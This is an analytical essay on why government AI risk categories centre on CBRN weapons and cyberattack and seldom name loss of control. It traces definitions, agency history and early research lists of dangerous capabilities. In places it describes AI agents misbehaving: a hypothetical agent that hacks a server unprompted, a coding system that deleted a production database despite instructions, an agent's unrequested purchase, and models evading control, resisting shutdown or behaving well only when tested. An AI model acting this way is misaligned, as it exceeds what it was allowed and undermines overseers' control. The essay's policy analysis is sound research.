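# Why official AI risk categories center on weapons and rarely name loss of control

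## What counts as naming a risk

Since 2023, governments have listed the dangers they expect from advanced AI in executive orders, laws, summit declarations and codes of practice for industry. These lists usually put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons at or near the top, followed closely by cyberattacks. Fewer lists include people losing the ability to direct or stop an AI system, though several official texts do name it. Each entry on such a list is an official risk category, meaning a kind of danger that a government document identifies for assessment, prevention or reporting.

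To explain why official categories include one danger and omit another, we first need to decide what counts as naming a danger. This is easy for weapons but hard for loss of control, because people who use the phrase disagree about what it covers, and because a mention in a preamble matters much less than a line in a budget.

### The basic terms

Security agencies group chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and materials under the abbreviation CBRN. In AI documents, CBRN risk nearly always means misuse, or harm that a person does using an AI system. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, profiled CBRN risk along seven dimensions and described a human attacker who acts on purpose, with a direct path from a capable model to the release of a CBRN agent and mass injury. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey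 by more than a hundred experts that governments at the AI Safety Summit initiated, lists biological, chemical and cyber risks under "malicious use" and loss of control under "malfunctions", alongside fabricated facts and faulty code.

Much of the knowledge at issue is dual-use, a term from export control and research oversight for things with both civilian and military or harmful uses. For example, a laboratory protocol that helps a vaccine researcher may also help an attacker. Governments worry mostly about frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the limit of current capability. They learn about these models through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a statement of research priorities, identifies the uplift study as one particularly relevant kind of test for misuse. Testers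 give one group of people the model and another group only other help, such as the internet, then set both the same task. The uplift is the difference in how well the two groups do.

Autonomy is a system's ability to pursue a goal over many steps without human direction. Deception is behavior that leads developers, testers or users to believe something false about what a system is doing or can do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines deception by observable outputs and their effects, so its definition doesn't assume that the system is conscious. Power concentration means that a small group, company or government gains lasting and unaccountable power by controlling advanced AI, which can happen without a weapon or a malfunction.

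### One break-in, two categories

Suppose a company runs an AI agent, a system that uses software tools and carries out long tasks with little supervision. A user tells it to break into a competitor's server and copy the customer database. The agent exploits an unpatched flaw and copies the database. Now suppose the user asks only for a market report. Partway through, the agent reaches a login page it has no password for, exploits the same flaw and copies the same database.

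The competitor loses just as much whether or not someone ordered the break-in. But an official with a list of risks would file an ordered break-in under cyber misuse and one that nobody ordered under loss of control, if the list includes that category.

The two cases also draw on the same skill. If an evaluator sets up a vulnerable server and instructs the model to attack it, the resulting score applies equally to both. The difference between the cases is one of capability versus propensity, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes as what a system can do versus what it tends to do. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI testing organization Apollo Research, define the terms more exactly. A capability is a behavior the system can perform under ideal conditions, with the best prompting and ample resources, and a propensity is a behavior it tends to show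 in real use, with ordinary prompts and safeguards in place. Evaluators have mostly measured capabilities, as *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out, and propensities are harder to test.

Misuse and loss of control can overlap. A user could order an AI agent to copy itself onto a server and ignore every later command. This would be misuse that leads to loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that someone might instruct a system to undermine human control out of malice, or because they believe less human control would be good.

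### What "loss of control" covers

Even when nobody told an AI agent to break into a server, the break-in counts as loss of control only under some definitions. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". An agent that hacks a server while writing a market report fits this description because it is not under reliable direction. It does not fit the glossary definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control", because the operator can switch the agent off.

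That second definition also varies somewhat. The chapter on the subject requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible", which is a different test because a clear path to regaining control can still be extremely costly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the chapter's wording because it confines the term to catastrophes.

Sources also disagree about how control is lost and who had it. The Singapore AISI text counts both passive cases, in which people gradually cede decisions to AI systems, and active ones, in which systems undermine the measures meant to contain them. The Safety Report's chapter covers only active cases. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control from the developer's point of view, as the point when developers can no longer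 reliably predict or steer the system's behavior. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes writers on the subject for often leaving control undefined. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and argues that control is always relative to somebody, so the user who ordered the break-in had it even though the owner of the server did not.

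Stix and colleagues started instead from descriptions of loss of control in 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. Most of the works did not use the phrase "loss of control", so the researchers looked for passages that told a causal story in some detail and fit at least one of four definitions: the EU Code's, those in earlier editions of the Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, and one in an American bill. That left 40 scenarios. They then kept the 12 whose outcomes they could put a price on, using published estimates or a rough calculation. Four of these ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the failure of critical infrastructure. The other four were a war, a cyber incident, an economic disruption and a case of human manipulation.

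They graded the twelve by severity, which is how many people suffer and how badly, and by persistence, which is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. Two thresholds divide the resulting graph into three degrees:

- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are easy to contain. Its ceiling is about $1.4 billion in losses. Stix and colleagues took that figure, adjusted for inflation, from a 2011 American risk assessment, where it marked the point at which a cyberattack on data becomes a national-level event.
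- **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage that people can still contain, with difficulty and perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** covers harm that is maximal and permanent, such as human extinction.

Eight scenarios were Bounded, four were Strict, and none was a Deviation. Stix and colleagues inferred that the literature does not use "loss of control" for small events, so they exclude Deviations from the term. The agent that hacked one server for a market report would be a Deviation, unless the losses exceeded a billion dollars. Two real cases they cite are also Deviations: a coding system that wiped a production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing, and OpenAI's agent Operator, which made a purchase when the user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. They concede that a literal reading of the EU Code would cover both cases, but they doubt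 that its drafters meant this, because the Code reserves "systemic risk" for harms with a significant impact on the European market.

The grading is cruder than the graph's two axes suggest, because each scenario effectively has only one number. Stix and colleagues used economic cost as a proxy for both severity and persistence, with the same estimate for each because the scenarios contain little information about persistence. One corner of the graph may also be empty because people who write AI scenarios write about disasters. The degrees are still useful as vocabulary, and Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a short summary of the work, offers them as approximate bands for that purpose.

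Systems engineers define loss of control without a damage threshold. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from a method that safety-critical industries have used for decades. The method treats an organization and its machines as a control loop. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to a process through an actuator and monitors the process through a sensor. Designers set safety constraints, which are limits the system has to stay within. When the system operates outside them, the controller has lost control, however small the damage.

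One possible constraint is that the agent may access only machines its user has a right to use. The break-in that nobody ordered violates this constraint, so the analyst looks for the part of the control loop that failed. The operators may have believed the agent could not exploit security flaws, or the activity log may have reached them an hour late. But the break-in that was ordered violates the same constraint. The engineering definition is therefore useful for finding faults in a particular system, but poor at distinguishing misuse from loss of control, which is the distinction official lists rely on.

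*Signals in the Noise* (2026) quotes a policy practitioner as saying that loss of control remains "poorly defined to date". Under most definitions, it means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system, but the definitions differ on how severe the situation must be and how long it must last. The same official text can therefore count as naming loss of control under a broad definition but not under a narrow one.

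### The documents and their force

An executive order is an instruction from the American president to federal agencies. It binds private companies only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power. A later president can revoke an order by signing a new one.

An institute mandate defines the work of a government body, such as the AI Safety Institutes that Britain and the United States each created and have since renamed. The mandate places no duty on companies, but it determines what the institute's paid testers work on. A summit declaration is a joint political statement by governments and has no legal force.

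Stix and colleagues cite California's Senate Bill 53, which is now binding law and counts loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that frontier developers should identify, respond to and report. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, is a bill that has not passed and so is not binding. It would have the US Department of Energy evaluate the likelihood of loss-of-control scenarios.

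Codes of practice are hard to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes the EU Code as non-binding, yet Uuk and colleagues describe loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess under it. Both descriptions are fair. Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but the EU's AI Act, a binding law, requires makers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks, and following the Code is one way to show that they have done so.

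Twelve companies published or updated voluntary safety frameworks in 2025, according to the Safety Report. The weakness of these pledges is that companies can rewrite them, and some have recently done so when a model crossed an earlier risk threshold, according to the Singapore AISI text.

### Four degrees of recognition

How fully a law or institution addresses a particular danger is separate from its legal force. A binding statute may mention loss of control once, in its preamble, while an institute with no legal authority spends half its budget on it. The table lists four degrees of treatment, with examples from an imaginary country.

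| Degree | What it takes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | The danger appears in the text, and nothing follows from it | "Ministers note concern that AI systems may one day escape human control." |
| Category | The danger is an item on the list of risks | "Severe risks are (a) biological weapons, (b) cyberattack and (c) loss of control." |
| Duty | Somebody has to do something about it | "Developers shall assess the risk of loss of control before each release." |
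| Funded test | Somebody has money and staff to measure it | "The institute receives 20 million crowns to test whether agents resist shutdown." |

The order reflects how much a government commits, but a danger can reach a higher level without passing through the lower ones. An institute can pay for tests that no law requires. A law can also require companies to assess a danger that nobody has a good test for, in which case they may produce little more than written reassurances.

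Three compatible explanations might account for why weapons reach the higher degrees more often than loss of control does. The first is that governments already had agencies for weapons and cyber threats, and those agencies took up AI as a new version of the dangers they knew. The second is that officials list what testers can test, and testers can check what a model knows about pathogens more easily than what it will do unprompted. The third is that officials, legislators and voters recognize a weapon at once, can say who is responsible for it and can justify spending money to counter it.

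## Before AI: how weapons and cyber threats got their own agencies

If officials took their AI risk lists from existing agencies, those agencies must be older than the lists and must have had something useful to offer. The weapons category predates the lists by about 75 years. The agencies' resources were mostly mundane: legal definitions, staff with security clearances, laboratories, and congressional committees that noticed budget cuts.

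### From a United Nations list to American law

The United Nations first defined weapons of mass destruction to divide work between two commissions, one for atomic energy and one for conventional armaments. The armaments commission needed to know which weapons lay outside its remit. In 1948 it settled on "atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons", plus any future weapon of comparable destructive effect. That wording appears in the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs' *New weapons of mass destruction; radiological weapons* (1990), a yearbook chapter that shows diplomats still discussing possible additions to the list four decades later.

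The commission could have defined the category by the amount of harm, whatever the means. According to TIME's *ARMAMENTS*, the American adviser Franklin A. Lindsay proposed to count any instrument or invention that could do as much damage as "a plague, a flood, a famine or an earthquake". An AI system that shut down a country's power grid for a winter might meet that test, whether or not anyone had ordered the shutdown. Under the 1948 definition, a new technology must be a weapon to count, however destructive it is.

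American law also defines weapons of mass destruction by listing them. The U.S. Code's *Definitions*, which Congress wrote in 1996, covers any weapon or device that can kill or seriously injure "a significant number of people" by releasing toxic chemicals, a disease organism or radiation. The criminal statute, *Use of weapons of mass destruction* (2020), is broader because it also covers any "destructive device", which includes ordinary bombs. Federal prosecutors could therefore charge the surviving Boston Marathon bomber under it in 2013 for a pressure-cooker bomb. Congress has edited this section several times since 1994. It replaced "poison gas" with toxic chemicals and their precursors in 1996, and "disease organism" with biological agents, toxins and vectors in 2002. Through all these edits, the crime has still required a person to use a weapon, or to threaten, attempt or conspire to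 use one.

### Tokyo and the anthrax letters

On March 20, 1995, members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. The next year, a speaker in the Senate said that the attack had killed 12 people and injured 5,000, and that a mistake in the delivery system had kept the deaths from reaching tens of thousands (Congressional Record, 1996). The sarin was also weak, at about 25 to 30 percent, which is well below military strength (Carnegie Endowment, 1999).

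Fifteen months after the attack, Senators Sam Nunn, Richard Lugar and Pete Domenici proposed to train and equip local authorities for such an event. In the Congressional Record (1996) for that day, Nunn describes a threat to American towns from "terrorists, malcontents, or representatives of hostile powers" with radiological, chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Strom Thurmond, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, cited the World Trade Center, Oklahoma City and Tokyo in support, although the bombers in both American attacks had used conventional explosives. Thurmond's complaints were about funding, chiefly for related programs in the former Soviet Union, and he did not dispute the danger. The resulting law required the president to act immediately and report to Congress by January 31, 1997, and it made the departments of Defense and Energy responsible for coordinating help for local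 officials.

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States and sickened 17 others. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the Army's own biodefense laboratory, who died before any trial. In June 2002, Congress passed a bioterrorism law that made laboratories register their stocks of dangerous pathogens. That November it created the Department of Homeland Security, which began placing air samplers in cities in 2003 to detect biological attacks. In 2004, Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years for vaccines and treatments.

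### The Homeland Security weapons office

In December 2017, Homeland Security brought much of this work together in a new Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office. *DHS Forms Office to Coordinate Efforts Against Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Crews, 2017) reported that the office was to lead the department's strategy under James McDonnell, who already ran its nuclear detection office. *Trump administration has gutted programs aimed at detecting weapons of mass destruction* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) described cutbacks at the office, including dozens of canceled training exercises and the departure of scores of scientists and policy experts.

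But the Democratic chairman and the senior Republican on the House Homeland Security Committee were among those who wrote to the department to protest the cuts, according to HSToday's *Bipartisan Bicameral Homeland Security Committee Leaders Press DHS on Reported Changes*. In October 2023, the office was about to lose its legal authority, the same month an executive order gave Homeland Security the job of studying AI and CBRN weapons. Government Executive's *Biden administration pleads for WMD office’s salvation* (2023) reported that hundreds of employees faced losing their jobs that December unless Congress acted.

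The office survived that deadline but closed within the next few years. Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS* reported that it had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors when the Trump administration's cost-cutting team was preparing to close it. The administration then proposed dismantling the office in its 2026 budget, "and Congress agreed", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026). By May 2026 the office no longer existed, although Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, noted that the statute establishing it was still in force and had not been amended.

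CBRN remained a category of the department's work after the office closed. A table in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026* lists transfers of the office's programs to other parts of the department, totaling about $375 million. The Federal Emergency Management Agency received about $217 million of that. CBRN risk assessment went to the department's policy office, and Congress ordered the secretary to appoint one official to coordinate the whole field. Coyle expects that official to have less influence than the assistant secretary who used to run the office. Even so, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* that by September 2026 the department's science directorate was planning "large investments" in detecting biological threats, with new test sites and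 new posts.

### Cyber agencies and dual-use controls

Governments first dealt with cyber threats through their intelligence agencies. President Truman created the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1952 to intercept foreign communications and protect American ones, and both jobs later came to center on computers. In 2009 the Pentagon set up Cyber Command to run military operations on networks and put the NSA's director in charge. Congress established the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in 2018 to handle civilian cyber defense. Britain had opened its National Cyber Security Centre two years earlier as part of GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency.

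CISA has since had troubles like those of the weapons office. *Agency Breakdown Department of Homeland Security DHS* (2026), by the advocacy group Revolving Door Project, says the cost-cutting team fired about 130 CISA employees in one day in February 2025. By June 2026, CISA was preparing to expand hiring again, according to *White House cyber office hire triggers leadership changes inside infrastructure security agency* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

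Dual-use controls grew out of the same concerns about weapons. Governments formed the Australia Group, an informal forum, in 1985 after Iraq had used imported materials to make chemical weapons. Its members require licenses for exports of listed chemicals, and they later added pathogens and laboratory equipment to the controls. The Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996 covers conventional arms and sensitive technology in a similar way, and its members added some hacking software to its control lists in 2013.

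Controls on research came later and were looser. In 2004 a committee of the National Research Council named seven kinds of biological experiment that deserved review in advance, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen easier to transmit. This was in effect a list of dangerous capabilities, nearly two decades before governments adopted one for AI. The US government turned a similar list into policy in 2012, after Ron Fouchier and Yoshihiro Kawaoka each altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between ferrets through the air.

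### What the agencies held

By 2018, then, an official who wanted to add AI to any of these fields could draw on a good deal.

| | CBRN weapons | Cyberattack | Dual-use goods and research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff with clearances | Weapons scientists at Energy Department laboratories; specialists at the FBI and Homeland Security | NSA, Cyber Command, CISA; GCHQ in Britain | Export licensing officers; few of the people who review biology experiments |
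| Legal definitions | Statutes of 1994 and 1996 | Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 | Lists of controlled exports and registered pathogens |
| Classified threat assessments | Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk assessments | Intelligence on foreign hacking units | Intelligence on foreign buyers |
| Test laboratories | Los Alamos, Livermore, Fort Detrick; Porton Down in Britain | The Pentagon's National Cyber Range | Mostly the weapons laboratories |
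| Congressional committees | Homeland Security, Armed Services | The same, plus Intelligence | House Foreign Affairs, Senate Banking |

No agency had equivalent responsibility for machines that escape human direction in general, though several had part of it. The closest match is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review most new autonomous weapons. It also requires realistic testing to reduce the chance that a weapon will attack an unintended target. Where the directive mentions loss of control, it means loss "to unauthorized parties", such as an enemy who hijacks a drone. It exempts cyber systems and unarmed platforms, and either exemption would exclude the AI agent that broke into a server while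 writing a market report.

Rocket launches are an older example. At American launch sites, a safety officer has long had the power to destroy a rocket that leaves its planned path, so an agency had both defined loss of control and assigned someone to respond to it. Financial regulators also had rules for automated systems. On August 1, 2012, faulty trading software at the brokerage Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission fined Knight $12 million under a 2010 rule that requires brokers to keep automatic limits on such systems. These rules worked tolerably well, but each covered only one industry.

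In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program, or worm, that spread much faster than he had intended and clogged thousands of machines. The Pentagon's research agency responded by funding the first national emergency team for computer security. Prosecutors charged Morris under the 1986 computer crime law, and an appeals court held that they had to prove he intended the unauthorized access, but not the damage. The worm had escaped its author's control, but the institutions that dealt with it classified it as a cyber incident and a crime because those were the categories they had.

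The standard method of assessing threats also favors harms with a hostile actor behind them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) gives the formula that Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies commonly use: risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat covers the actors, intentions and capabilities behind a harm. An analyst who applies the formula to the unordered break-in will look for a hostile actor and find none. With threat set to zero, the calculated risk is also zero, however exposed the server was and however large the loss. *Converging Risks*, which received funding from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns about extreme AI risks, treats the formula as a rule of thumb and discusses AI systems as possible threat actors. An analyst must accept that a machine may count as an actor before using the formula this way.

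### Two theories of official attention

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde offer a more general account of why some dangers get this treatment. They argue that a danger becomes a security issue through speech. Someone presents it as a threat to the survival of something valued, such as a state, and claims that it justifies measures outside ordinary politics. If the audience accepts the claim, the issue is "securitized". The audience is more likely to accept it when the speaker holds a position of authority and can point to things people already fear, such as tanks. When a threat keeps coming back, governments build permanent bureaucracies to handle it and no longer have to argue the case each time.

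Loss of control fits half of this theory very well, since it involves the required threat to survival and point of no return. Before 2023, however, it lacked an authoritative speaker and a familiar object to point to, while weapons had both. The theory therefore predicts that AI lists will begin with dangers that defense officials have already securitized, and that people who want attention for AI will describe it in those terms. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a primer for national security practitioners from the Washington think tank CNAS, roughly follows this pattern. It describes many catastrophic AI risks as "variants on issues" that the American government already ranked high, such as biological attack and nuclear escalation, though it also lists loss of control among the technical problems.

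James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* argues that to tax, conscript or plan, officials need to make a complicated society "legible" by reducing it to a few standard facts that they can record and compare. Scott's opening case is German forestry in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Foresters measured a forest by its volume of saleable timber and left out the fodder, berries and medicines that villagers took from it. Then they replanted forests to match their timber tables, with a single species in straight rows. The first crop did well, but later ones did badly because the foresters had removed things the soil depended on. Scott's theory predicts that official lists of AI risks will favor those that can be given a standard score, and that developers will in time shape their models and safeguards to suit the scores.

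Scott's legibility is mainly about measurement, so it supports the explanation that officials list what testers can test. Political legibility, the ease with which voters and legislators recognize a danger and assign blame for it, is closer to Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's theory of securitization. If researchers devised a cheap, repeatable test of whether an agent resists shutdown, Scott's theory implies that shutdown resistance should soon appear in official lists. Securitization theory implies that little would change until someone with standing, such as the head of an intelligence agency, called it a threat to the country and was believed. Nuclear weapons give some support to securitization, because AI lists include them even though secrecy makes a model's nuclear knowledge hard for anyone outside a few government laboratories to score.

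### Vogel on bioweapons assessments

Scott's book also discusses at length the practical skill that a boat pilot or a farmer has but cannot fully write down. Administrators tend to overlook this kind of skill. Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of science and technology then at Cornell, found that American intelligence analysts were overlooking it in biology.

In *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, Vogel (2013) examined the Soviet anthrax program, the mobile weapons laboratories that Iraq was alleged to have before the 2003 invasion, and two experiments in building viral genomes. Vogel argued that social factors, in laboratories and in government, had shaped the American assessments. Patel, who heard Vogel speak that year, wrote that analysts took a highly technical view. They concentrated on codified knowledge, which can be written down in a paper or protocol, and overlooked the tacit knowledge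 needed to use it. A Belfer Center policy brief based on Vogel's work likewise criticized most assessments of the bird flu experiments for dwelling on technical minutiae. Vogel's longer article behind the brief, *Expert Knowledge in Intelligence Assessments*, concluded that analysts lacked the resources to evaluate such experiments properly.

The rival view had support within the agencies. *Need for Greater Multidisciplinary*, an article on the CIA's website, calls it the "biotech revolution" model and reports that Gerald Epstein, then a Homeland Security official for CBRN policy, described it at a workshop. In this model, biotechnology advances along a fixed linear or exponential path, and as information, materials and expertise spread, more people can do dangerous things with them.

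The Aum Shinrikyo case can be read in two ways. The cult had money, trained scientists and access to the published literature, but it still produced weak sarin and a poor way of spreading it. Its attempts at biological weapons failed altogether. The senator concluded that only a mistake had saved tens of thousands of people. Vogel's argument suggests that we should expect such mistakes from people who have the recipe but little practice. The anthrax letters also support Vogel's argument if the FBI was right that Ivins sent them, since he had handled the bacterium for years.

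Vogel's finding has limits. Suppliers now sell kits and services that replace some of what used to take years of lab work, so a barrier that held in 1995 may be lower today. The rarity of biological attacks is also ambiguous evidence, because good prevention could explain it too. AI has revived almost the same argument. A language model can easily pass on written knowledge, and government institutes began running uplift tests in 2024 to find out how much unwritten knowledge it can also teach.

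### Whether the categories track real dangers

A simpler explanation for why weapons and cyberattack have lasted as categories is that they are dangerous. Sarin and anthrax have killed people, and states have spent heavily on both. A former head of the Homeland Security weapons office made this case in The Hill's *The US can’t afford to dismantle DHS’s Weapons of Mass Destruction Office*, asking readers to imagine a swarm of drones spraying a chemical agent over a packed stadium. The writer had an interest in the office, but the technology for such an attack exists, and there is precedent for chemical attacks.

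This objection is right about the origin of the categories. Congress acted after the Tokyo sarin attack and again after the anthrax letters, so events explain much of what might otherwise be attributed to bureaucratic habit. The objection also explains why no office existed for loss of control. In 2018 no general-purpose system was capable enough to escape human control to any great extent, so an agency for the problem would have had little to do.

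Real danger is a weaker explanation for how the categories are drawn. A government that ranked dangers only by expected harm would have had good reason to prefer Lindsay's definition and little reason to put a pressure cooker in the same class as a nuclear bomb. Real danger can lead a government to create a category, and budgets and committees can then keep its boundaries in place after the dangers shift. The dispersal of the weapons office in 2026 is consistent with both influences. Congress abolished the office but kept paying for its work, including $34 million for Securing the Cities, a program that helps local authorities detect nuclear and radiological material. Members could vote for that funding because they feared a dirty bomb or because they wanted the grant for a home city.

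## 2018 to mid-2023: researchers' lists of dangerous capabilities reach government

Researchers began listing the dangers of AI several years before governments did, and one prominent early list had no biological weapons on it. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018), in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed the ways people might use AI to cause harm. The 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, OpenAI and a few other organizations. They sorted their scenarios into three domains:

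- Digital security: automated phishing, discovery of software flaws and hacking; floods of humanlike traffic; automated cybercrime chores; machine selection of victims; poisoned training data; and copying a company's model by querying it repeatedly.
- Physical security: terrorist use of commercial drones and self-driving cars, weapons that make unskilled attackers effective, one person attacking with many drones, robot swarms, and attacks launched from far away.
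- Political security: automated surveillance of dissidents, faked videos of leaders, personalized disinformation, automated influence campaigns, floods of false or distracting information, and manipulation of what platforms show their users.

In one scenario illustrating the list, a cleaning robot with a bomb inside finds a finance minister and explodes. None of the scenarios involves a germ or a poison. The report grew out of a 2017 workshop at Oxford for experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism, and the scenarios closely match those specialties. Biological and chemical attacks may be missing because biosecurity was not among the invited fields, or because no chatbot in 2018 could talk anyone through a laboratory protocol.

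*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) excludes loss of control. It covers only cases in which a person or organization sets out to undermine someone's security, and it leaves unintended harm to a separate literature on AI safety. It also excludes races between developers who neglect safety and conflicts that fast autonomous weapons might escalate, though it calls such threats "real, important, and urgent". Researchers had therefore separated misuse from loss of control in their own work before official lists did.

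One of the report's arguments stayed in use longer than its list did. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to let more people carry out a given attack, because software would supply the skill they lacked. Their example was a self-aiming, long-range sniper rifle. Five years later, researchers and executives were applying the same argument to biological weapons.

### Nine capabilities, then four

In May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) proposed that developers test their models for the ability to cause harm on a very large scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper listed nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offense, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition,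 long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. A model with situational awareness can tell whether it is being trained, tested or deployed. A model capable of self-proliferation can break out of its environment, earn money, and use that money to rent computers and run other AI systems.

Only one of the nine entries covers weapons, and its example is a bioweapon. Several of the others would help a system escape human oversight as much as they would help a human attacker.

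Shevlane and colleagues also wanted alignment evaluations, which would test what a model tends to do. Testers would check whether it pursues goals that nobody gave it, seeks power, resists being shut down or colludes with other AI systems against people. The researchers expected these tests to be the hardest to build. If a chatbot says it doesn't mind being shut down, that reveals little about what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown. A model with situational awareness might also behave well only while being tested.

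As a precaution, "Model evaluation for extreme risks" suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming misuse or misalignment. Under this rule, a capability score is useful for assessing both kinds of danger. For example, a test of whether a model can break into a vulnerable server is relevant whether a person orders the break-in or the model does it unprompted. The rule also makes alignment tests easier to postpone, since a regulator can act on capability scores alone.

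The paper also called for some evaluations to be "legible", meaning that they present risks in a way that requires little technical understanding, and it told developers to "educate policymakers". Testers were therefore designing evaluations that policymakers could understand before any government had adopted their lists.

The list changed again when testers used it. In its review of earlier work, *ANCHOR* (2026) names the five domains in which Phuong and colleagues tested Google's Gemini models in 2024: persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, self-reasoning and CBRN. CBRN is a category that a weapons office would recognize. The nearest entry in the 2023 paper, which Mary Phuong also worked on, was "weapons acquisition".

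In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, took the step from testing to law. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting requirements for developers, and possibly licenses. Regulation of this kind needs a definition of the models it covers, and they defined frontier models as those that could have "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". They gave four examples:

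- letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons
- producing and spreading persuasive, individually tailored disinformation
- carrying out cyberattacks that could cause catastrophic harm
- "evading human control through means of deception and obfuscation"

"Frontier AI Regulation," published in July 2023, left out planning, political strategy, AI development and situational awareness, which "Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks" had listed that May. It kept deception as a means of evading human control, and it put first the risk that AI could help non-experts make weapons. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued that October, used almost the same words about evading human control in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model."

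The evidence for the four examples was uneven. For chemical weapons, Anderljung and colleagues cited an experiment in which a drug-discovery system, asked for the most toxic molecules it could find, produced more than 40,000 candidates. For evading human control, they cited theoretical arguments and conceded that it was unclear whether models would develop in that direction, though they thought it "rash to dismiss the possibility". They were the researchers closest to government in mid-2023, and they kept loss of control on their list. The shorter list in their introduction also included it but dropped cyberattack.

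### From extinction to biology

The best-known warning of the year came between the two papers. It was a single sentence calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), dated May 30, lists the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the signatories.

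The sentence invokes two dangers that governments already had agencies for to convey how serious AI risk is, as securitization theory would predict. It doesn't specify how AI might cause extinction. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, described some possible ways in an email to CBS, including AI-made bioweapons (Bova, 2023, *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*).

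Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also signed. On July 25, 2023, he testified before a Senate subcommittee alongside Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) divided the risks of AI by when they would arise. Short-term risks, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy, were already present. Medium-term risks would arrive in two to three years, when AI might help people cause large-scale destruction, above all with biology. Long-term risks concerned autonomous systems that people might fail to control, which at the extreme could threaten humanity as a whole.

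Amodei asked the senators to focus on the medium term. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether its models could supply the difficult steps in making a biological weapon, including knowledge not found on Google or in textbooks. The models could supply some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from past progress, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would be able to supply all of them within two to three years.

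A senator alarmed by the extinction statement would still have had to work out what might cause extinction, which agency should deal with it and what a bill could require. Amodei answered these questions for biology. In his scenario, the attacker was a malicious person without specialist training, and the danger could arrive within a senator's current term. Congress could require models to pass safety tests before release, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, could oversee the tests. Amodei also offered senators private briefings, a familiar way for Congress to learn about weapons.

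The testimony contains unusually direct evidence for the political legibility explanation. Amodei wrote that the "abstract and distant nature" of long-term risks made them hard to approach through policy, and suggested addressing them indirectly, through more imminent risks "that serve as practice for them". The testimony also gives some support to the other two explanations. Amodei thought government should lead testing, especially "in domains where they have specialized expertise", which in practice meant national security. On measurement, he wrote that misuse of biology, cyber systems and radiological materials *should* have top priority in testing, while tests *could* also measure whether autonomous systems can escape control. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, was already trying to develop such tests.

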